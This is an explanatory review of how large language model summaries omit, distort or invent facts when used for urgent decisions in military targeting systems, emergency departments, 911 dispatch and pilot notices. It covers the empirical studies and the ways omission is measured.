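# Omission and distortion in machine summaries used for time-critical operational decisions

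## Machine summaries and decisions with a deadline

A machine summary is a short text that a computer program produces from a longer source, such as a night's radio messages, a patient's medical record or the recording of an emergency call. The program is usually a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now act on these summaries in settings such as command posts, emergency departments and dispatch rooms, where they may have only minutes to decide. They often have no time to open the source, so a fact missing from the summary can't influence their decision unless they already know it.

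### What makes a decision time-critical

A decision is time-critical when waiting does about as much harm as a wrong choice and the person deciding cannot read the whole source first, because it is too long or inaccessible. Under this definition, a surgeon with a bleeding patient and a one-page chart is not making a time-critical decision, because the surgeon can still read the page. Nor is an accountant who has ten thousand pages to review but a free month in which to at least sample them.

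Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured the length of the notes available to doctors when a patient arrives at the emergency department. The median was 58,662 words, according to a published *Correction* (2024), which would take almost four hours to read at 250 words a minute. One patient in five has a chart as long as *Moby-Dick*, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's own account of the research, *Call me Dr. Ishmael*. Rotenstein and Molina (2024), in *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*, discuss a study of 79 emergency physicians elsewhere in the United States, who spent a median of 6.82 minutes in the electronic record per patient encounter. The comparison is rough because the hospitals are different, but that doesn't matter when the reading would take hours and doctors spend minutes in the record.

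Reading more would not always improve decisions, either. Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that AI should condense field data for commanders, and they cite research in which extra information improves decisions up to a point, then worsens them. Their article opens with a vignette in which a Ukrainian intelligence officer sees a single alert about a suspected armored column and requests a strike "without needing full feeds or layered reports." The vignette ends at the explosion, so the reader never learns whether anything in those feeds would have changed the request.

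American regulation of medical software depends partly on whether clinicians have time to check its recommendations. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Such software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other things, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet this condition, because the clinician probably has no time for the review. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not defined when a decision counts as time-critical. In the agency's examples, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can stay outside device oversight, while one that predicts an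 event within the next 24 hours cannot.

### Where people use such summaries in 2026

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the American military's main platform for intelligence and targeting. The system puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed the system from 179 data sources in 2024. Language models are one of its many components. They let users question the system in plain language, analyze uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of objects that image-recognition software has flagged.

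The language model's role in choosing targets is harder to establish. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to draw up and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign against Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude is an interface that links Maven's other modules and makes no targeting recommendations itself. The two accounts may be compatible. An officer who asks in plain language for a ranked list could get an answer worded by a language model, even if other software found every target on it. That answer would still be a summary and would have the gaps that summaries have.

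*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes a hackathon at which a US Pacific Air Forces team used a language model to condense incoming mission reports, a job that otherwise took several operators and weeks of working time. It also describes Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open sources for thousands of intelligence analysts. The article warns that invented statements could be catastrophic if such summaries reach senior decision-makers in a conflict, but the warning does not cover omissions.

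In hospitals, the usual machine summary is a chart summary. Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, reported in early 2026 that clinicians used its summary feature, Insights, more than 16 million times a month. Much of that use is preparation for visits, which is seldom urgent. Stanford's ChatEHR is closer to operational work. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system loads a patient's record into a language model and lets clinicians ask questions about it. Summaries are the most frequent request, at about 30% of queries. The system also automatically screens patients for transfer to a unit for less severe cases, so staff don't have to review about 120 charts a day by hand. An earlier pilot drafted shift summaries for nurses, but only an eighth of the drafts were rated usable in the evaluation. Penn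 Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, was still testing *Chart Hero*, an assistant whose answers link back to the record, in January 2026.

Emergency dispatch is at an earlier stage. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centers that were only evaluating AI, and it covers AI of every kind. Sumter County in Florida, which handles about 80,000 calls a year, uses a Motorola system to transcribe and summarize every incoming 911 call so that dispatchers can share the information with responders in near real time, its 911 coordinator says in Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. On Motorola's own blog, Nogueira (2025) quotes a customer who says dispatchers like to copy and paste the call summary into the dispatch system because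 it saves typing. Responders may then be reading text that nobody in the dispatch room wrote. These accounts come from the vendor and its customers, and they include no count of what the summaries leave out.

Before every flight, pilots must read NOTAMs, heavily abbreviated official notices of matters such as closed runways and restricted airspace. In the old format, a critical runway closure looks the same as a minor notice, as the US aviation regulator, the FAA, acknowledges in *Comparison Old To New NOTAM*. In July 2026, the flight-planning software company ForeFlight (2026) announced a feature that uses AI to rewrite each notice in plain English. The rewrite is shown as the main text, and the pilot taps to see the original. The Weather Company offers airlines a tool that also ranks the notices by importance, according to Flying's *Here's a Way for Pilots to Avoid NOTAM Fatigue*. If software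 rewrites notices one by one, every notice stays on the list, and a fact can be lost only within a notice. Ranking adds a second risk, because a pilot in a hurry may stop reading before the end of the list. The deadline is less strict than on a 911 call, but pilots still have a departure time to meet.

### How a language model makes a summary

The model receives an instruction and the source as one long text. The instruction might be to summarize the messages for the duty officer in at most 150 words. The model then writes the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, at each step picking a likely continuation of everything before it. Unless the designers add one, the program has no separate step for listing all the facts and removing some. The length limit still forces the model to leave facts out, but it does this as it writes, and the reader gets no list of what was omitted.

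A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so long sources need some preparation. In ChatEHR, the clinician first chooses which kinds of data to load and from what period. The software fetches those parts of the record, counts the tokens and picks a suitable model. If the text still exceeds the model's window, the software splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. Only 35% of the queries that Shah and colleagues logged were under 120,000 tokens, very roughly 90,000 English words. This preparation can drop a fact before the model writes anything. For example, an allergy recorded in 2019 never reaches the model if the clinician loads only the past two years. Two facts that matter only in combination may also end up in different chunks.

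Summarizers also differ in whether they copy or rewrite. An extractive summarizer selects sentences from the source and joins them unchanged. Language models mostly write abstractive summaries, which put the content into new words and often merge several passages into one sentence. Every sentence in an extractive summary appears in the source, although it can still mislead when separated from a later correction. Rewriting fits more into the same space and reads better, but it can introduce statements that nobody in the source made.

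### The bridge

An invented case helps distinguish the possible errors. A duty officer has to send a convoy whose heaviest vehicles weigh 60 tonnes across a river within minutes. Forty messages have come in during the evening. The officer has no time to read them and opens a machine summary instead.

The messages contain 20 facts that bear on the choice. Four are decisive, meaning that knowing any one of them would change the officer's choice. One of these is that engineers have found a cracked pier and lowered the bridge's load limit from 70 tonnes to 40. The summary gives 10 of the 20 facts, all of them true. It includes the other three decisive facts but omits the new load limit.

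This is an omission, because the summary leaves out a fact that was in the source and that the reader needed. It is a silent omission, because nothing in the summary reveals the gap. If the summary had ended with the line "six engineering messages not covered," the load limit would still have been missing, but the officer would have known whom to call.

Whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on who reads the summary. Liang, a physician who took part in a Stanford trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries, told Stanford's news service (2026) about a draft that highlighted a patient's anemia. The patient's primary care team needed to know about the anemia, although it was not central to the hospital stay and the ward did not need it in the summary.

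A distortion keeps a fact from the source but changes its strength, certainty, timing, scope or status. If the engineers wrote that the bridge would "probably" carry 60 tonnes, a summary that read "bridge carries 60 tonnes" would be a distortion. A fabrication, which many people call a hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support at all, such as "engineers inspected the bridge at 22:00 and cleared it" when no message mentions an inspection. Similarly, Shah and colleagues count a procedure that appears nowhere in the record as a hallucination, and a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5 as an inaccuracy. Under the definitions above, the wrong lab value is a distortion.

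An officer has a better chance of catching a fabrication than an omission, because a fabrication appears in the summary and can be checked. The officer may remember that the engineers were somewhere else at 22:00, notice that the line conflicts with another one, or radio the engineers to ask about it. Many fabrications will still get through, especially those that fit what the reader expects. To catch the missing load limit, the officer would already have to be wondering what the bridge can carry tonight, and then notice that no line answers the question. Even then, the limit might be absent because none of the forty messages included it.

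The two basic measures of a summary's quality reflect the same difference. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's statements that the source supports, and coverage is the share of the source's relevant facts that the summary contains. The bridge summary scores 10 out of 10 on faithfulness and 10 out of 20 on coverage, or 3 out of 4 if only the decisive facts count. To measure coverage, someone has to read the source and list the relevant facts, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Faithfulness is easier to check because the checker only has to look up each of the summary's statements in the source. The Stanford team monitors its summaries this way, but the officer's summary would pass such a check.

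## How language models drop and alter facts when they summarize

When a summary of messages about a bridge omits its load limit, the summary alone doesn't show why. The model may never have received the engineers' message, may have kept something else in its place, or may have folded it into a vaguer line about the bridge. Researchers tell these causes apart by changing one condition at a time, such as the maximum summary length or the order of the messages, and comparing the resulting summaries. This method works well for establishing that a condition matters but poorly for establishing why, and most of the proposed explanations are still guesses.

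### A length limit forces a choice

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and tracked which facts remained at each length. The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 90 meeting transcripts, and sections of research papers in astrophysics and computational linguistics. For each kind of document, the team compiled questions that summaries usually answer, such as which treatment a trial tested. One model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. Another checked what share of those claims the summary supported.

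Even 10-word summaries of the trial abstracts kept the topic of the study and the condition being treated. The study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Both are caveats that tell a doctor how much weight to give the finding. When the team ran a model five times, the model kept largely the same claims, so rerunning it is unlikely to help a reader who suspects that something is missing.

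The models' choices of which facts to keep matched specialists' priorities only weakly. Eighteen specialists rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and the correlation between their ratings and what the models kept averaged 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-4o reached 0.25, hardly better than the 0.22 of a baseline that selected content at random. All three physicians gave the statistical results of a trial the top rating of 5, while the models' behavior corresponded to a rating of about 2.5.

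Some of this gap arises because the specialists often disagreed with each other. In astrophysics their ratings correlated at only 0.16, so no model could have matched all of them. But agreement with the models was also weak for meetings, where the raters' own correlation was 0.60. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and rating a question is a different task from writing a summary, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Asking a model what matters is also a poor way to predict what it will keep. When models rated the same questions, their ratings correlated at only 0.33 with what they kept in their summaries.

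An obvious remedy is to tell the model what to include. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) gave 12 models the definitions of 26 items that a case summary should contain, then compared the models' summaries of 100 American civil rights cases with summaries by legal experts. Each case was a bundle of court documents about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens long. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recovered 55.3% of the checklist facts in the experts' summaries, and 66.6% of the checklist facts in its summaries matched the experts'. For ten of the 12 models, the second figure was at least 10 points higher than the first, so they omitted more than they added. The models handled filing dates well but often missed settlements, which are rare but can decide how a case ends.

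The models could find many of these facts. When they worked through the documents chunk by chunk and filled in the checklist as they went, they recovered 28 points more on average than the leading models' summaries did. But a filled-in checklist can be longer than a summary, so the gain may come from closer reading, from having more room to write, or from both.

### The place of a fact in the input

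In early tests with long inputs, models answered questions best when the answer was near the beginning or end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle." Summaries show a similar but less regular pattern.

In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed), presenting each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Position accounted for roughly 4 to 7% of the variation in similarity, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect. The experiment therefore shows that the summaries leaned toward the first article, but not that they dropped any particular fact from the other two.

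*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports a similar lean toward the opening within single documents. The summaries' average similarity to the opening ranged from 0.828 to 0.860, compared with 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. The difference is tiny and could be because the opening of a news item often contains more of the important information. Ma's design rules out this explanation by rotating the same articles through every position.

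Position effects are less consistent in more recent models. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, tested nine models on sets of two or four videos, rotating the order so that every video appeared in every position. On pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first video better, by about 15% of the pair's combined coverage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second better, by about 18%. With four videos, both differences shrank to around 2%, and GPT-5.4's reversed direction. Each condition had only 27 groups of videos, so some of this may be noise. Still, a duty officer can't rely on a rule such as "put the important message first," because the best position depends on the model and the material.

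Xu and colleagues also read the weaker summaries from GPT-5.4 and found them vaguer. In one case, the human description had men changing tires, while the model's had a pit stop and loose tires. A fact in a bad position may therefore appear in a form too general to act on, such as "engineers active at the bridge" in the bridge case.

The usual explanation for position effects involves attention, the calculation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), tokens at the two ends of the input tend to receive high weights regardless of their meaning. That would be consistent with a model favoring the first article. But this explanation does not easily account for two current models leaning in opposite directions on the same videos, and reordering the inputs cannot test it.

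When a source exceeds the context window, software often summarizes it in chunks and then merges the partial summaries. Ou and Lapata (2025) warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that this merging can amplify fabrications. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 models on legal and narrative texts, supplying passages from the source during the merge improved the results.

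Merging also does not reliably reunite facts that the split separated. Suppose one chunk contains a message that crossing 3 now carries only 40 tonnes, and another contains a message that the convoy will use crossing 3. Neither message looks urgent within its own chunk, and if the first round drops either one, no later round can connect them. This risk follows from how the procedure works, but Ou and Lapata's experiments focused on fabrication and did not measure how often such losses happen.

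A larger context window avoids the splitting, but models can still do worse on long inputs. In Dou and colleagues' tests, the three models that accept a million tokens scored 4 to 11 points lower on the longest cases than on the shortest. GPT-5 didn't decline, but it scored lower than the other three on the shortest cases. The longest cases were different lawsuits, and probably more complicated, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

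### Qualifiers fall away

A summary can report a finding but omit the words that limit it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about a specific group into a statement about a whole category, moved a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

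In one example, the original says that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo. Other changes that the study counted are much milder. One original said that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and the summary said that it "does not" significantly increase them. The study measures broader wording, and not every broader sentence would mislead a doctor.

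The researchers also varied the instruction. One version asked only for a summary, one told the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries, out of 100, that contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Step-by-step request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
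| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in summaries from every model tested except Claude. Claude's summaries did not differ reliably from the abstracts in this respect, though the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet still drew a broad conclusion in 40 of 100 summaries. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

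Human summarizers did better on the same material. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries. These experts write for other doctors, so summaries written by a university press office might not have done as well against the models.

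Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is responsible, because developers tune models on human ratings and raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely. They suggest that asking for accuracy may have failed for the same reason that people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one. They tested neither idea, and the second seems doubtful for a program that predicts text.

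They also did not test operational messages, but the same three changes are easy to imagine there. "The patrol saw no vehicles on the east road between 21:00 and 22:00" could become "the east road is clear," and then "use the east road." Summaries lose caveats outside medicine too. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that qualifying facts fell from 25% of the facts in company filings to 9% in the summaries.

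### Conflicting reports become one account

When reports contradict each other, a summary can describe the disagreement or leave it out. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied this using reviews of 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews per film. For about 40% of the films they examined, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of 10 on criteria that included how clearly they showed the disagreement.

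The method made a large difference even with the same model and reviews. Qwen3-14B scored 6.36 when given all the reviews and told to reflect the full range of opinions, but 2.66 when it first answered a series of questions about the reviews and then summarized the answers. GPT-5 scored 6.66 with the direct instruction, while two small Llama models scored 1.18 and 3.25. Small models probably smooth over conflict less than the Llama scores suggest, because in the paper's worked example both Llama models produced programming instructions instead of a summary. However, in a manual check of 50 films, the researchers also found Llama summaries that simply followed the majority.

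Their remedy no longer leaves the decision to the model that writes the summary. A separate model first records whether each critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects of the film. A formula then calculates how far every possible set of verdicts is from each critic's verdicts and selects the set with the smallest total distance. A language model then turns that set into prose. This method raised the two Llama models' scores to 6.42 and 6.79.

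GPT-5, however, fell from 6.66 to 5.13, possibly because of the formula. If it simply adds up the distances, it favors the verdict that most critics hold on each aspect, which amounts to a majority vote. The writing model then receives the information that the critics disliked the script and liked the acting, but not that a third of them admired the script. This simplification helps a weak model but deprives a strong one of information it could have used.

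When reports about a bridge conflict, the dissenting report may be the only one that is up to date. If nine messages from the afternoon call the bridge open and one from 22:10 gives the new load limit, a majority vote or a compromise is no use to the duty officer. The summary needs to give both versions with their times. Aghaebe and colleagues tested models on opinions, which can differ without anyone being wrong, so their results show that a minority view can vanish but not how models handle a correction.

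### A reassuring phrase replaces an abnormal value

The failures described so far omit or weaken a fact. A summary can also report a normal result when the data show an abnormal one. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a person with dementia whose home monitor recorded a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 177 on April 20, 2019. The summary for that day reads, "Blood pressure remained within normal limits," although the benchmark's threshold for an abnormal systolic reading is anything above 140.

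This is both an omission and a fabrication. It is worse for the reader than an omission alone, because a doctor who wonders about the patient's blood pressure finds an answer in the summary and has no reason to look further.

One test used 100 days of monitoring data from a dataset of 56 people with dementia. The researchers used fixed rules to find every reading outside the normal range and every abnormality that lasted at least 30 minutes, then checked whether the models' summaries mentioned them. Four open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) first received the raw readings as text. Three reported none of the abnormal readings, and the largest reported 2.1%. When the same models received daily averages, extremes and warning flags, they reported between 18.8% and 36.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from charts with the thresholds marked, reported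 45.7% of the abnormal readings and all of the prolonged abnormalities.

The scoring behind these figures required an explicit label such as "high blood pressure," so a summary that gave the number 177 without comment would have counted as a miss. The instruction for raw readings did not list the normal ranges, while the other two did, and the one for charts even supplied the phrase "Abnormally High" for the model to copy. Because only Gemini worked from charts, nobody can tell whether the charts or the stronger model produced the better result. Even with this help, more than half of the abnormal readings went unreported.

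The readability of the summaries did not indicate whether they had dropped or altered facts. An automated judge gave 4 out of 5 for clarity to one Llama model that reported no abnormalities, and 2.71 to Gemini's summaries.

Shukla and colleagues suggest that a model may write "within normal limits" about a reading of 177 because long strings of numbers are difficult to handle. The improvement with precomputed statistics fits that explanation, although the instructions changed at the same time. The wording could also come from clinical notes, where "within normal limits" is very likely to follow "blood pressure remained." The benchmark doesn't test this second explanation or count how often missed readings came with false reassurance.

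The second case is a distortion. A patient's systolic pressure peaked at 188 at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55. The summary correctly described the pressure as abnormally high but gave a peak of 150 and placed the episode between 13:00 and 13:30. A doctor reading the summary would see a mild, half-hour rise instead of a severe one that recurred over more than three hours.

### What newer models have changed

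Newer models keep more of the source and invent less. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) finds that OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were the most faithful to the source, especially on long documents. Human raters gave GPT-5 4.48 for completeness and 4.42 for faithfulness, but 3.17 for conciseness, the lowest of the five systems they compared. Part of the gain may therefore come from writing longer summaries, and a 150-word limit would remove that part.

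People still write better summaries than language models when they have time. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, on texts ranging from news and popular science to Chinese fiction and European law. Raters who didn't know which was which ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of the comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, though those by GPT and Claude read more smoothly. The human lead on content was larger for newly written summaries that no model could have seen in training. None of the texts were clinical notes or conversations, and an officer with five minutes can't use a human summary that takes an hour to write.

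Liu and colleagues report that altered quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order remain common errors and are hard to detect. They also found that models follow the order of the source more closely than people do. The newest message could therefore end up at the bottom of a duty officer's summary.

Progress on these causes is uneven. GPT-5 can represent conflicting opinions well when instructed to. Position effects remain in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and are now harder to predict. In Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison, the newer models mostly did worse than the older ones at keeping qualifiers, but the newest model tested dates from early 2025. The blood-pressure benchmark is the least informative about current systems because its worst results come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

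## How omissions are measured and how often they occur

To measure omissions, researchers have to decide what counts as one fact, whether the summary includes it, and whether the reader needed it. These decisions vary between studies and can change the published rate more than the choice of model does. Omission rates for medical summaries range from about 3% to 61%, and much of that variation comes from what the researchers counted.

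### From two texts to three percentages

The first step is to split the source and the summary into single facts. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of machine-written meeting minutes, a sentence in which Sarah presents the budget and the team agrees to postpone the launch counts as two facts. If it counted as one, a summary that included the budget presentation but omitted the postponement would get full credit or none. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses whole sentences instead, partly because a language model that extracts facts can itself omit or alter clinical details.

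Evaluators next match the summary against the source to check faithfulness, and the source against the summary to check coverage. Matching is hard because a summary can include only part of a fact. If the bridge summary had read "heavy vehicles to use another crossing," it would have given the consequence of the new load limit but not the limit itself. Lin and colleagues therefore used three labels: absent, indirectly covered and directly stated. Two clinicians who compared 300 sentences from patient records with doctors' summaries chose the same label for 81% of them. More than half of their disagreements were over whether a fact was absent or indirectly covered.

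Finally, people who know the job mark which source facts the reader needed, and which of those would have changed the reader's choice. They should do this before seeing the summary, because a fluent summary can make whatever it contains look like the main point. Each of the three measures is then a ratio, calculated here for the bridge summary.

| Measure | Formula | Bridge summary |
|---|---|---|
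| Faithfulness | summary statements that the source supports ÷ all summary statements | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% |
| Coverage | relevant source facts in the summary ÷ all relevant source facts | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |
| Coverage of decisive facts | decisive facts in the summary ÷ all decisive facts | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |

The 100% score does not reflect the missing load limit. A summary that said only "the bridge has two lanes" would also score 100% if a message mentioned two lanes. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) makes a similar point about commonly used automatic scores, which mainly check whether the source supports what the summary contains.

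The 75% is not reassuring either, because omitting one decisive fact is enough to send the convoy onto the bridge. None of the three measures records what the reader would do, so some researchers also count decision flips.

*A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* measured coverage on Irish intensive-care records. Physicians listed the important events in each patient's stay, and none of the three models identified more than 40% of them. The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2, all now several generations old.

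### Weighting facts by harm

Plain coverage treats the load limit like any other relevant fact. Weighted coverage is meant to correct this. Each fact gets a weight, and the total weight of the facts in the summary is divided by the total weight of all the relevant facts. If each decisive fact weighs 5 and each of the other 16 weighs 1, the relevant facts weigh 36 in total. Those in the summary weigh 22, so weighted coverage is 61%.

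Weighting the facts raised the score from 50% to 61%, although the convoy is no safer. The score rose because the summary contains three of the four heavily weighted facts, which make up for the missing load limit. If the load limit alone is given a weight of 50, the score falls to 22 out of 81, or 27%. An evaluator can choose that weight in hindsight, but setting such weights is much harder before anyone knows which fact will be missing. Counting missing decisive facts separately avoids this problem, because the other facts in the summary cannot offset a missing one.

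CrisisFACTS, a shared evaluation of disaster summaries, gives a useful fact 1 point, a redundant one 0.5, and a poor or late one 0, according to *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024). Giving no credit for late facts would suit a duty officer's needs too. But CrisisFACTS builds its list of facts by pooling what the competing systems submitted, so if every system misses a fact, it isn't on the list and no system loses points for omitting it.

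Medical researchers more often rate the harm that each error could cause. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) rated errors in GPT-4's summaries from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The errors averaged 0.57. Omissions averaged 0.67 and fabrications 0.42, so both were mild on average.

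The average does not show how serious the worst errors were. Two omissions scored 4, meaning they could cause permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol, and another left out the measured pressure inside a patient's eye. The worst error, which scored 6, was a fabrication. GPT-4 filled in a redacted passage with a probable stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine. These three errors came from 100 summaries, so at most 3% of the summaries contained an error scoring 4 or higher. One physician assigned all the scores, and another might have scored the errors differently.

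### How far raters agree

Raw agreement can overstate how reliably reviewers identify omissions. Williams and colleagues report that their reviewers initially agreed on 91.9% of these judgments, but the reviewers checked ten parts of each summary, and most parts had no omission. Two people who each flagged 5% of the parts at random would agree on about 90% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

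Raters agree well when they only have to say whether a fact is present. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on completeness and 0.80 on faithfulness. They answered yes or no for one fact at a time, and a human minute-taker had already decided which facts were worth recording.

Raters agree less when they have to decide which omissions matter. Lin and colleagues showed two board-certified clinicians 250 passages that a program had flagged as possible omissions from hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful omissions, but both did for only 71. The average is therefore 5.6 omissions per summary if one clinician's judgment is enough, or 2.8 if both must agree. Neither clinician had treated the patients, which may have made the judgment harder.

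Agreement on what a summary omits also depends on the type of document. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared two clinicians' lists of omissions using a score that is 1 when the lists match exactly and 0 when they share nothing. The lists scored 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for consultation notes.

Written criteria seem to help with grading severity. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two language models grade how serious it would be to lose particular details from a clinical note. Without written criteria, the models' kappa was 0.18. With them, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of items, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain. A clinician from outside the study then applied the same criteria to 12 findings, matching nine grades exactly and coming within one grade on the other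 three. This small test suggests that people can use the criteria too.

### Emergency notes, patient charts and transfer calls

Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize the emergency physician's note from each. The median note was about 800 words long, and the median GPT-4 summary was 235 words. Two emergency medicine residents independently compared every summary with its note and settled disagreements by discussion or with a senior physician.

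| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 50% | 47% |
| Fabrication | 64% | 42% |
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |

GPT-4 invented far less information than its predecessor but omitted facts almost as often. Its summaries were also more than a third shorter, which left less room for facts. A fifth of them omitted a finding from the physical examination. Individual summaries left out a heart murmur, all the radiology results, and the concern that a patient had overdosed on Tylenol.

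The 42% fabrication rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The notes had names and other details blacked out for privacy, and the most common fabrication (15 cases) was GPT-4 filling in a blacked-out passage. A doctor's own chart has no such gaps. The omission figure doesn't have this problem, but it comes from short notes about patients who went home, not from the long charts of the sickest patients. Both models date from June 2023, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

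Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool more like the one a doctor opens when a patient arrives. Ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, six of them from emergency medicine, tried Epic's chart summaries on recent patient records and commented on 147 of them. In their comments, they noted missing information 46 times, noted fabricated or wrong information five times, and praised the summaries 71 times.

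Nobody systematically checked the summaries against the charts, so the 31% and 3% figures include only problems the physicians happened to notice, and omissions are harder to notice. The figures therefore can't be read as omission and fabrication rates. The study's kappa of 0.64 describes how consistently two reviewers sorted the comments into categories, so it doesn't show how many problems the physicians missed. At least one of the five errors was a distortion rather than a fabrication, since the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when a cardiologist had called it "severe."

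The tool ran on the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. Physicians complained about such technical limits 27 times, once because only two notes had fitted. A larger context window would fix that, but would not necessarily have stopped the tool from omitting that a patient's doctors were assessing her for a kidney transplant, since this was in one of the notes it had received.

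Of the three, *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to a time-critical decision. The calls concerned patients with a suspected heart attack of the kind that needs a blocked artery reopened quickly, which most American hospitals can't do. A doctor at the first hospital phones a cardiologist at a larger one, who accepts the patient, but a different doctor who didn't hear the call may treat the patient on arrival. The team transcribed 31 calls with speech-recognition software and had GPT-4o summarize them under fixed headings, such as medications given and minutes since the chest pain began.

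Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to be given, and the summary listed it as given. The next doctor may be unable to spot this distortion of status. They can remeasure a suspicious blood pressure, but nothing in the summary would confirm or rule out a dose. If they believe the summary, the patient may go without the drug.

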